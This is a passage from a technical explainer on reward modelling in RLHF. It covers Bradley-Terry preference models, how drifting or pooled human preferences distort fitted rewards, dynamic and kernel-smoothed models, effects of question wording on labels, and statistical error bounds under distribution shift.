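Nadia can pick the better of two answers even if she couldn't have written either, which makes comparisons easier to collect than demonstrations. To turn her picks into a reward, the learner needs a rule that links scores to choices. Most RLHF methods use the 1952 Bradley-Terry model, which is the two-option case of Boltzmann choice and gives each option a single score.

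### Deriving the formula

Luce's choice rule, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, gives every option $y$ a positive weight $u(y)$. A person picks an option with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of everything on offer. With two options and $u(y)=\exp(\beta r(y))$, this becomes

$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{e^{\beta r(y)}}{e^{\beta r(y)}+e^{\beta r(y')}}=\sigma\big(\beta[r(y)-r(y')]\big).$$

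The weight depends only on the option, so the rule assumes that Nadia will use the same weights if she compares the same answers again in six months.

Sun, Shen and Ton (*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, 2024) start from a fixed score plus a random error, as Zeng and colleagues do, but treat the error as a personal bias that differs between labellers. They assume that the difference between a labeller's biases on two answers is an independent draw from the standard logistic distribution, whatever the prompt and the answers.

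Independent biases from a standard Gumbel distribution have this property. Let $\Delta=r(y)-r(y')$ and suppose the bias on $y$ is $t$. Then $y$ wins if the bias on $y'$ is below $t+\Delta$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-(t+\Delta)})$. Averaging over $t$ and substituting $v=e^{-t}$ gives

$$P(y\succ y')=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-t}e^{-e^{-t}}\,e^{-e^{-(t+\Delta)}}\,dt=\int_0^\infty e^{-v(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,dv=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

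This derivation assumes that the scores and the distribution of the biases are both constant over time, but one can relax either assumption alone. If the scores stay fixed but the biases have scale $b_t$ on date $t$, the probability is $\sigma(\Delta/b_t)$, so $\beta=1/b_t$ changes while the reward does not.

In this derivation, the randomness comes from which labeller answers. Sun and colleagues point out that the formula also follows if the labellers' scores are fixed and the comparison is random. A crowd in which nine in ten people prefer answer A therefore has the same choice probability as one person who picks A nine times in ten.

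### What votes can identify

Nadia's votes determine only the product $\beta[r(y)-r(y')]$, however many she casts. Adding the same number to every score leaves this product unchanged, so a win rate can stay the same while standards rise. Doubling every score and halving $\beta$ also leaves it unchanged.

The product equals the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that $y$ wins to the probability that it loses. Suppose Nadia picks A over B 90% of the time in the first half of the year and 60% in the second. Her log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.41. She may now see a smaller advantage in A, or she may like A as much as ever but read less carefully, so that $\beta$ has fallen from 1 to 0.18. Votes on a single pair can't distinguish these explanations.

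Votes on several pairs can help distinguish a change in $\beta$ from a change in the scores. Changing $\beta$ multiplies all the log-odds by the same factor, and it can't reverse a preference if $\beta$ stays positive. If some log-odds shrink in magnitude while others grow, or if a preference reverses, the scores must have changed, provided that the choice model is right.

### Pooling two periods

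If Nadia makes the same number of comparisons in each half of the year, A wins 75% of them overall. The log-odds of 75% are 1.10, but the average of the true differences is $(2.20+0.41)/2=1.30$. More votes bring the estimate closer to 1.10 rather than 1.30. The two numbers differ because a vote share can't exceed 100%, so a very strong preference raises it only a little more than a fairly strong one does.

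The learner can fit the discrepancy by changing $\beta$. If it keeps the scores from the first half and re-estimates only $\beta$ from the whole year, it gets $\beta=\tfrac12$, since $\log 3=\tfrac12\log 9$, and would conclude that Nadia's choices were noisier than they were. More generally, Son and colleagues write that changes in preference over time appear as label noise.

With three periods, pooling can reverse the ranking. If A wins 99.9% of the comparisons in one month, 25% in the next and 20% in the third, its pooled share is about 48%, so B gets the higher score. But the average of the three monthly score differences is 1.47 in favour of A. If the scores measure how much Nadia cares, this average is the better guide to what would serve her over the three months. If they only measure how predictable her choices are, the pooled share may be the better guide.

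Average scores and vote shares can conflict even when nothing changes over time. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) give an example in which preferences among three answers fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with scores of 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$. One policy gives the answer scoring 0 two-thirds of the time and the answer scoring $\log 9$ otherwise. Its average score is 0.73, compared with 0.69 for a policy that always gives the third answer. Yet the third answer wins, on average, 50 out of 99 comparisons against the first policy's answers.

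With only two options, a Bradley-Terry model can match any pooled percentage, so the fit can't reveal a problem. Adding a third option changes this. Suppose that in the first half of the year Nadia prefers A to B and B to C, each at odds of 9:1. Bradley-Terry then requires odds of 81:1 for A over C. In the second half she is indifferent among all three, either because her taste has changed or because $\beta$ has dropped to zero.

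| Pair | First half | Second half | Pooled votes | Prediction from the neighbouring pairs | Best fit to all pairs equally |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A over B | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 66% |
| B over C | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 66% |
| A over C | 99% | 50% | 74% | 84% | 79% |

Each half-year's votes fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the pooled votes don't. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. In the pooled votes, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C are about 0.85 each, which sum to 1.69, but the log-odds of A over C are only 1.07. Averaging probabilities does not preserve this additive relation, so a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models is not in general a Bradley-Terry model.

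Two groups of labellers with constant tastes, where one group is indifferent between the options, would produce the same table, so a failure of additivity doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

### The fitted reward depends on which pairs people compare

No single set of scores fits all three pooled percentages, so the learner has to compromise, and it favours the pairs with the most votes. Munos and colleagues make this precise. Suppose both answers in each comparison come from a policy $\pi$, and let $r^\pi$ be the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward with unlimited data. Up to a constant factor, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the score of answer $z$ is

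$$\pi(z)\Big[P(z\succ\pi)-P^\pi_{BT}(z\succ\pi)\Big],$$

where $P(z\succ\pi)$ is the true probability that $z$ beats an answer drawn from $\pi$, and $P^\pi_{BT}(z\succ\pi)$ is the fitted one. At the best fit this derivative is zero. The model therefore gets every answer's average win rate against $\pi$ right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

This implies their theorem that if people's choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward depends on the policy that generated the answers. Suppose the fitted probability for some pair $y,y'$ is wrong, and $y'$ then becomes more common in the data while every other answer becomes proportionally rarer. The fitted and true win rates of $y$ agreed on average before the change, but they differ against $y'$, which now has more weight. The old scores no longer match the average, so the best-fitting reward must change.

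In the example with A, B and C, suppose the policy produces A and C equally often. If B makes up 5% of its answers, the fitted difference between A and C is about 1.10. It rises to 1.30 if all three are equally common and to 1.64 if B makes up 90%. Nadia's votes on each pair follow the same pooled percentages in all three cases.

The top-ranked answer can also change with how often the policy writes each answer. Munos and colleagues describe three people who each rank three answers consistently, but whose combined votes form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability two-thirds. One person who held those three rankings in three successive months would produce the same pooled votes. If the policy writes B half the time and the others a quarter each, A gets the highest reward because it usually beats the most common answer. For the same reason, B gets the highest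 reward if C is the most common, and C gets it if A is the most common.

Training a policy to favour the highest-scoring answer makes that answer more common, so the next reward model fitted to the policy's output may favour a different one. Munos and colleagues argue that this is why RLHF has to relearn its reward model in each round. Exogeneity can therefore fail for the fitted reward even when it holds for people, meaning that the policy doesn't affect how they choose between any two answers.

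They propose a preference model that takes both answers as input and predicts the probability that one beats the other. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the predictions don't depend on how often each pair appears, though with finite data they may. But the model still assumes that voters come from one unchanging distribution. In the earlier example, it would learn the pooled 74% preference for A over C, which is correct for the whole year but wrong for each half.

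Developers can rarely check additivity in reward-model data, because the check requires several comparisons that share answers. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. In RLHF, people usually compare each answer only once, which gives $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ answers. The number of comparisons needed to estimate $N$ unrelated scores grows at least as fast as $N\log N$. Reward models avoid this requirement by computing scores from features of the text, so that votes on one answer inform the scores of similar ones. They therefore mix votes from different dates even when no two votes concern the same answer.

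### Letting the scores change

A dynamic Bradley-Terry model adds the missing date:

$$P_t(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(r_t(y)-r_t(y')\big).$$

If nothing links the scores on different dates, each date needs enough data of its own. The scores have finite estimates only if every split of the options into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other. Otherwise the likelihood keeps rising as the scores of the unbeaten group go to infinity. Daily data seldom meet this condition. In the 2009–10 National Basketball Association (NBA) season, 30 teams played 1,230 games on 164 days, so on an average day half the teams didn't play.

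Researchers therefore assume that scores change in some regular way. *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments* (Glickman, 1999), motivated by chess ratings, develops a fast approximate method for populations of tens of thousands of players. Its model adds a normally distributed step to each score between periods, $r_t(y)=r_{t-1}(y)+\eta_t$, where $\eta_t$ has mean zero and variance $\nu^2$. When a player has no games, the estimate of their score stays the same and its variance grows by $\nu^2$ per period. Setting $\nu=0$ makes the scores fixed. Estimates carry over from earlier periods, so no period needs a full set of comparisons, but the result depends on choosing a sensible $\nu$.

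Cattelan, Varin and Firth (2013), in *Dynamic Bradley–Terry modelling of sports tournaments*, compute a team's strength as a weighted average of its past results. For home games the update is

$$a_t=\lambda c\,z_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)a_{t-1},$$

where $z_{t-1}$ is 1 if the team won its previous home game and 0 if it lost, and $c$ converts results into strength. Away games have their own $\lambda$ and $c$, so four numbers describe the changing strengths of all 30 teams. The estimates of $\lambda$ for the NBA were 0.043 at home and 0.025 away, which means that a home result loses half its weight after about 16 further home games.

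The model fits much better than a version with $\lambda=0$, with a log-likelihood of −752 against −831. But setting $\lambda=0$ makes all teams equally strong as well as keeping their strengths constant, so the better fit is weaker evidence of change than it looks. A more informative comparison is with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which gives each team its own fixed strength. Cattelan and colleagues used both models to predict the second half of the season, refitting after each day of games. The average squared error was 0.409 for the fixed-strength model and 0.421 for the dynamic one. In Italy's Serie A football league, the errors were 0.450 and 0.451. The dynamic model predicted almost as well with far fewer parameters, but neither season shows that allowing for change improved the predictions.

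Their model does more than let a team's strength change over time, because it also assumes that a win directly raises the team's strength in later games. If the model were applied to chatbot answers, Nadia's vote for an answer today would make the same answer more likely to win tomorrow. That assumption may be reasonable for sports teams, but it would be an odd way to model a person's taste.

A more flexible approach appears in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020), which assumes only that win probabilities change gradually, with a limit on how far they can move in a given time (a Lipschitz condition). To estimate the scores on date $t$, the method replaces each count of wins by a weighted count,

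$$\tilde w_t(y,y')=\sum_s K\Big(\frac{s-t}{h}\Big)w_s(y,y'),$$

and fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the result. Here $w_s(y,y')$ is the number of times $y$ beat $y'$ on date $s$, and the kernel $K$ gives more weight to dates near $t$. If $K$ gives every date at least some weight, the condition on groups of options only has to hold for the pooled data. A and B can meet in January and B and C in June, and the method can still estimate all three scores in March.

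Choosing the width $h$ involves the same trade-off as choosing the size of a bundle of trajectories in Sivakumar and colleagues' method. With $n$ comparisons spread evenly over the whole period, about $nh$ fall inside the window, so the random error is of order $1/\sqrt{nh}$. Change in the score inside the window adds an error of order $h$. The two errors balance when $h$ is of order $n^{-1/3}$, and the total error is then also of order $n^{-1/3}$. Halving the total error takes about eight times as many comparisons, whereas a fixed score would need four times as many.

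The smoothing repeats the pooling problem on a smaller scale. If preferences change little within the window, the mixture is close to a Bradley-Terry model, so the smoothing does little harm. But if Nadia's taste reverses on 1 July, a window centred on that date mixes equal numbers of old and new votes, and the model gives both options the same score even though she was never indifferent between them.

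If the true probabilities on a given date don't follow a Bradley-Terry model, the method estimates the closest Bradley-Terry model for that date. By the same reasoning as in the theorem of Munos and colleagues, this closest model still depends on which pairs people compared, even though the scores are now specific to a date.

Most answers used to train reward models appear in only one comparison, which is too little data to track how each answer's score changes over time. Son and colleagues instead make the date an input to a reward function shared by all answers and give recent votes more weight. This requires the date of every vote and, as with sports teams, some limit on how fast the scores change.

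### Changing the question changes the votes

Even if scores are constant and the same for everyone, votes can depend on how the researcher collects them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught participants the scoring of a game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid, then asked them to compare short stretches of play. Because the researchers had set the reward, they could check which rule people used to turn it into choices.

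One rule, called partial return, adds up the rewards within each stretch. Another, called regret, measures how far the decisions in a stretch fall short of the best available ones. The researchers illustrate the difference with a lottery. Suppose a £1 ticket has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning £100. A winning buyer gains £99, so partial return ranks that outcome above not buying. But buying loses 90p on average, so regret ranks not buying higher. Both rules can use the Bradley-Terry formula with the same reward function, but they still predict opposite choices.

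In one experiment, the researchers showed 39 people the partial return of each stretch while they chose, and showed another 43 the regret. A control group of 42 saw neither number. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers, but their choices moved towards the rule that matched the display ($p<0.01$ in both cases). The researchers measured fit by comparing how probable each rule made the choices, after scaling the reward by the constant that fitted best. This scaling plays the role of $\beta$, so a general difference in how noisy people's choices were could not by itself favour one rule.

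Real labelling projects can't display these numbers, because the reward is what they are trying to learn. The researchers therefore trained people to apply a rule themselves, with ten participants per group. This also moved choices towards the intended rule in both cases ($p<0.01$). When another set of participants learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged a different game, training in partial return still had an effect, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired the participants. The control group's choices were also fairly close to regret already, which left less room for improvement.

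The smallest intervention changed only the question, with nine participants per group. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved choices towards partial return ($p<0.05$). Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved choices slightly towards regret, but the shift was not significant.

In a version of the game with random teleportation, ten people answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers intended this question to favour a third rule, which counts the rewards in a stretch and the prospects at its end. The question did not significantly move choices towards that rule, but it did significantly move them towards the regret rule.

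These shifts also affected the rewards an algorithm learned. When people saw the numbers, rewards fitted to their choices led to near-optimal play more often than the control group's did at almost every dataset size. Training people in regret also helped. Training them in partial return within the same game made the learned reward worse, even though their choices fitted the assumed rule better. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the reward from partial returns.

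The evidence is strongest for displaying the numbers, which was tested on the largest groups, and weaker for changing the question. The significance tests compare individual choices, but each person made dozens, so any correlation among one person's choices would weaken the evidence from groups of nine or ten. The participants were also applying a reward they had just learned, and people judging chatbot answers by their own standards may be easier or harder to influence.

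Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present these interventions as a way to get data that suit the algorithm. But if a platform rewords its question in July, the votes can change while everyone's reward stays the same, and the estimates from a dynamic Bradley-Terry model would show a change in taste. Nobody can rule this out from a log that has the date of each vote but not the wording of the question. The researchers also cite earlier studies in which people overrode their own judgments when they believed their answers would train an AI system, so that belief alone can change the labels.

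## Independent, identically distributed comparisons and the error bounds for reward models

Even a correct choice model gives only an approximate reward when it is fitted to a finite number of votes. Statisticians bound the error in terms of that number, usually by assuming that the comparisons are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same distribution and none affects another. The i.i.d. assumption combines several of the six claims about fixed preferences, and the proofs don't need all of them.

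### A bound for linear rewards

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards of the form $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ known numbers, called features, that describe a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The features usually come from the last hidden layer of a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives $d=4{,}096$ for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

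Let $y_i$ and $y_i'$ be the first and second response in the $i$-th comparison, whichever won, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the labeller prefers the first and 0 otherwise. Write $v_i=\phi(x_i,y_i)-\phi(x_i,y_i')$ for the difference in features. The Bradley-Terry model then gives $P(z_i=1)=\sigma(\theta^*\cdot v_i)$, where $\theta^*$ is the true parameter. Let $\hat\theta$ be the maximum-likelihood estimate from $n$ comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

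$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v_iv_i^\top.$$

$C$ is a universal constant, $B$ is the largest allowed length of $\theta$, and $L$ is the largest length of $\phi$. The notation $\|u\|_M$ means $\sqrt{u^\top M u}$. The small number $\lambda$, multiplied by the identity matrix $I$, keeps the matrix invertible if some features never differ between responses. Finally, $\gamma=1/(2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB})$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible score differences. (Zhu and colleagues write $LB$ in the statement of the lemma, but their proof gives $2LB$.)

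With $\lambda=0$, the squared error on the left is

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big((\hat\theta-\theta^*)\cdot v_i\big)^2,$$

the mean squared error in the score difference over the pairs that people compared. The bound makes this error small on those pairs, but says little about pairs that differ in other ways.

The bound is more useful for showing how quickly the error falls as comparisons are added than for estimating the error itself. If $LB=1$, no true score difference exceeds 2, and $\gamma\approx0.105$. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, the bound on the typical error is about $1.9C$, which is close to the maximum difference of 2 if $C$ is near 1. Reducing the bound to $0.19C$ takes 10 million comparisons.

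### Which step needs which assumption

Take $\lambda=0$ and let $\ell(\theta)$ be the average negative log-likelihood. Let $e_i=z_i-\sigma(\theta^*\cdot v_i)$ be the difference between a label and its expected value. The gradient of the loss at the true parameter is

$$\nabla\ell(\theta^*)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e_iv_i.$$

Each $e_i$ has mean zero, so the gradient also has mean zero. This step requires the shared $\theta$, because the expected value of the label $z_i$ is $\sigma(\theta^*\cdot v_i)$ only if $\theta^*$ produced it. It also requires the choice model to be correct.

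The next step shows that the gradient is probably close to its mean. Its expected squared size is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n\mathbb{E}[e_ie_j]\,v_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}v_j.$$

Independence makes $\mathbb{E}[e_ie_j]$ zero whenever $i\ne j$, so only $n$ of the $n^2$ terms remain. Since $\mathbb{E}[e_i^2]\le\frac14$ and the $v_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}v_i$ sum to $nd$, the total is at most $d/(4n)$. Zhu and colleagues then use a concentration inequality, which also relies on independence, to get a bound that holds with high probability, and this adds a $\log(1/\delta)$ term.

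The last step turns a small gradient into a small parameter error. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss is $\frac1n\sum_i\sigma'(\theta\cdot v_i)v_iv_i^\top$, which is at least $\gamma\Sigma$. With $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^*$, this curvature gives

$$\ell(\hat\theta)\ge\ell(\theta^*)+\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\cdot\Delta+\frac\gamma2\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2.$$

But $\hat\theta$ minimizes the loss, so $\ell(\hat\theta)\le\ell(\theta^*)$. Rearranging and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

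$$\|\Delta\|_\Sigma\le\frac2\gamma\|\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

This step assumes nothing about where the labels came from. The second derivatives don't contain the labels at all.

No step of the proof requires the queries to be identically distributed. Zhu and colleagues describe the prompts as draws from a fixed distribution, but they state the lemma conditional on the queries, so each $v_i$ is fixed and only the labels are random. The bound would still hold if a developer asked about tax in the first thousand comparisons and poetry in the next thousand. The labels needn't be identically distributed either, since each has its own probability. However, the choice of queries must not depend on earlier labels, so data collected adaptively over rounds require a different argument.

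### Drift leaves a bias in the gradient

Suppose now that $\theta_i$ produced the $i$-th label and that the developer wants the current parameter $\theta_T$. The curvature step still works with $\theta_T$ in place of $\theta^*$, but the gradient no longer has mean zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\nabla\ell(\theta_T)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\sigma(\theta_i\cdot v_i)-\sigma(\theta_T\cdot v_i)\big]v_i.$$

More data reduces the random part of the gradient but not this mean, unless the share of outdated labels falls.

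For example, suppose the only feature is 1 for answer A and 0 for answer B, so that $\theta$ is A's advantage over B. Nadia makes the same number of comparisons in each half of the year, and picks A in 90% of them in the first half and 40% in the second. Her current $\theta_T$ is the log-odds of 40%, or −0.41. Over the whole year she picks A 65% of the time, so the gradient at $\theta_T$ has mean $-(0.65-0.40)=-0.25$, regardless of the number of comparisons.

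The estimate is 0.62, the log-odds of 65%. With 20 votes, the usual 99% confidence interval runs from −0.59 to 1.83 and includes her current value. With 10,000 votes in the same proportions, the interval runs from 0.57 to 0.67 and excludes her current value by a wide margin.

The size of the drift limits the damage. Because the slope of the logistic function is at most ¼, the bias adds at most

$$\frac1{2\gamma}\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big((\theta_i-\theta_T)\cdot v_i\big)^2}$$

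to the error bound. The square root is the typical change in score difference since people gave their labels. A developer who can limit this change can therefore still bound the error, but the bound won't go to zero.

Son and colleagues reduce the bias by multiplying the log-likelihood of a label from date $t$ by $g^{T-t-1}$, with $g$ between 0 and 1. They assume a limit on the total change but allow sudden jumps. The weights also limit what the learner can gain from a longer log. With one comparison per date and $g=0.95$, the weighted data never contain more information than $(1+g)/(1-g)=39$ equally weighted comparisons.

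### Why pessimism no longer protects the policy

Even with a constant $\theta$, a good average fit doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues show this with four responses whose rewards depend on two features, with true weights −1 and 0.1. (Their example has a third feature, but it is zero for every response.)

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
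| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The log contains $n-1$ comparisons of response 1 with response 2, and one comparison of response 2 with response 3. That one comparison is the only information about the first weight, and it favours the worse response with probability $\sigma(-1)\approx0.27$. If it does, the fitted weight is positive, and the policy that maximizes the fitted reward chooses response 1 or 2 rather than response 4. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 can't correct this, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every $n$.

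Their remedy is pessimism. The learner builds a confidence set $\hat\Theta$ containing every allowed $\theta$ within the error bound of $\hat\theta$. It then gives each policy the lowest value that any $\theta$ in the set would assign it,

$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_{\theta\in\hat\Theta}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\theta\cdot(\phi(x,\pi(x))-u)\big],$$

and chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $\hat J$. The vector $u$ is a reference point, which the learner needs because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. In the example, responses 1 and 2 have very low worst-case rewards, because the first weight is so uncertain. The learner avoids them, and its loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

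To prove the general guarantee, let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy relative to $u$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat J$. The last is at most zero if the true parameter is in the confidence set, because the lowest value in the set then can't exceed the true value. That leaves the first bracket, which is at most twice the radius of the set times a coverage factor, $\|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))-u]\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}$. This factor is large if the comparisons contain little information about the best policy's responses. The prompt distribution $\rho$ matters here, although the lemma didn't require it, because the guarantee concerns average performance on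 future prompts.

Under drift, the last bracket can be positive because the confidence set may not contain $\theta_T$. Suppose B is the reference, with value zero. After 20 votes, Nadia's lower confidence limit for A is −0.59, so a pessimistic policy gives her B, which she currently prefers. After 10,000 votes, the limit is 0.57, so the policy gives her A, even though A's current value to her is −0.41. The larger dataset makes the policy worse because the confidence set shrinks around the wrong value.

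One response is to widen the confidence set. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) proves guarantees when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons is corrupted, also by combining such sets with a pessimistic policy. One can treat outdated labels as corrupted. Raising A's share in the first half of the year from 40% to 90% means flipping half of that period's labels, or a quarter of the total. If up to a quarter of all labels may be wrong, a pooled share of 65% is compatible with any current share from 40% to 90%. This range just includes Nadia's current preference, and a pessimistic policy would choose B. However, the developer has to know $\varepsilon$, and more votes of the same kind can't narrow the range.

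### Bounds for neural reward models

Developers usually train the features along with the final layer, which makes the reward nonlinear in its parameters. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to this case, but the extended bound has an extra term that doesn't vanish as $n$ grows, even with constant preferences. They leave removing this term as an open problem.

Sun and colleagues instead bound the error in predicted choice probabilities. They measure it by the expected logarithm of the ratio between true and predicted probabilities, truncated so that one very bad prediction can't make it infinite. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error of a suitable neural network falls at the rate

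$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)s}{(1+\alpha)s+d}},$$

where $s$ measures how smooth the true choice probabilities are, $\alpha$ is a further regularity constant, and $d$ is the number of features. The theorem assumes that training gets close to the best possible fit, and that the true reward is a fixed function of known features. The labels follow Sun and colleagues' choice model, with independent logistic errors.

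The bound shrinks very slowly when there are many features. With $s=2$, $\alpha=0$ and ten features, halving it takes 64 times as many comparisons. With 4,096 features, it takes $2^{2049}$ times as many, a number with more than 600 digits. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful text usually lie near a surface of much lower dimension, which might explain why reward models work better than this in practice. Sun and colleagues' rate, however, depends on the full number of features, $d$.

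*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a bound on the error in estimating both the mean and the variance of the reward. Preference labels alone can't identify both, so the method adds labels based on two distinct anchor thresholds. The bound has an estimation error term that shrinks as both datasets grow, and an approximation error term that depends on how flexible the fitted functions are.

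For neural models, the query distribution matters again. Sun and colleagues measure error as an average over pairs, and their training pairs come from the language model that the developer is about to change. A reward model with low average error on those pairs may have a higher error on responses from the changed model.

### When the queries shift but the labels do not

A log collected over several weeks can violate the i.i.d. assumption if the queries change, if people start labeling the same queries differently, or if the labels depend on one another. Lambert describes commercial data collection in which all three could happen. Under a typical contract, the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks while it and the developer refine their goals and methods. Developers also prefer comparisons of responses from their current family of models, so the queries change as the models do.

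Query shift alone may need no correction. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that if the model family contains the truth, no method can improve on ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. The prediction error is of order

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\mathcal I_S^{-1})}{n},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ measure how much information about $\theta$ a typical training query and a typical target query contain. Suppose that length is the only feature and has little effect on choices. If training pairs differ by 100 words and target pairs by 300, the ratio is about nine, so the developer needs about nine times as many comparisons to reach the same error.

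But if the family doesn't contain the true reward, the best-fitting reward depends on which answers people compare, as Munos and colleagues showed. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) apply this to policy training in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The initial policy $\pi^1$ generates the training responses, but the reward model has to score responses from later policies $\pi^i$. Even with unlimited labels, the fitted reward may not be the best one for those responses.

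Their correction is importance weighting, which gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the current policy would produce. For a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$, the weight is

$$\frac{\pi^i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi^i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

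The preference probability cancels, so the developer can compute the weight from the two policies without collecting new labels. The probability cancels only if people label a given pair exactly as they did before.

Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, which can be very large for text. If the new policy makes each token of two 50-token responses 10% more likely, the weight is $1.1^{100}\approx13{,}800$. Ackermann and colleagues therefore limit the weights in their language-model experiments, partly by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns 13,800 into about 1.01. This reduces the variance but reintroduces some bias.

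They tested the method on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model, using a larger reward model in place of human labellers. The larger model's scoring stayed fixed, so the experiment tested query shift without preference change. Summaries from ordinary RLHF beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the full method, which trained the policy in three stages and refitted the reward model for each later stage. But the full method also changed the penalty, which kept each policy close to the previous one rather than to the first. In a separate single run, ordinary RLHF scored 59.6%, the new penalty alone 67.5%, and the full method 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The new penalty may therefore account for much of the improvement.

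### When people label the same queries differently

Importance weighting can't correct for a change in the labels without information that the developer lacks. The correct weight for an old label $z$ on query $q$ is $P_T(z\mid q)/P_t(z\mid q)$, the probability of that label now divided by its probability when the person gave it. Nadia used to pick A 90% of the time and now picks it 40% of the time, so an old vote for A should have weight $0.4/0.9\approx0.44$, and an old vote for B should have weight $0.6/0.1=6$. To calculate either weight, the developer must already know the 40% figure.

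A researcher can detect such a change by giving the same people comparable queries again, as Keswani and colleagues did in their study of kidney allocation. Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed every attention check. The results cover the 404 who also completed at least three sessions, of whom 132 completed all five. Each session contained 60 comparisons between patients described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Sessions were up to three days apart, and the study lasted up to two weeks. Apart from the repeated scenarios, the patients' features came from the same distribution in every session, so query shift can't explain the results.

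People changed their answers to repeated scenarios more often when the scenarios involved more trade-offs, or when the person's fitted model scored the two patients similarly. Both patterns are consistent with a constant $\theta$, because Boltzmann choice is least predictable when two options have similar scores.

The evidence that $\theta$ changed comes from the separate logistic models for each session. The researchers compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients and corrected the agreement for chance. Agreement tended to be lower when the sessions were further apart (rank correlation −0.12, $p<0.001$). Since each model used only 60 answers, two models would disagree somewhat even if the person's preferences were constant, but that sampling error shouldn't grow with the time between sessions. The trend is weak, and the significance test may overstate the evidence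 if it treats all pairs of sessions from the same person as independent.

Keswani and colleagues also divided participants at the median of each kind of stability. A neural Bradley-Terry model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable in both their answers and their models than for the 147 who were stable in both. Some of this gap would exist without any drift, because inconsistent choices are harder to predict. In the unstable group, errors also increased with the number of comparisons since training, which is better evidence of drift. The increase was significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and just missed significance for the second ($p=0.06$). The researchers expect larger changes over periods longer than the days they studied.

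### When labels depend on one another

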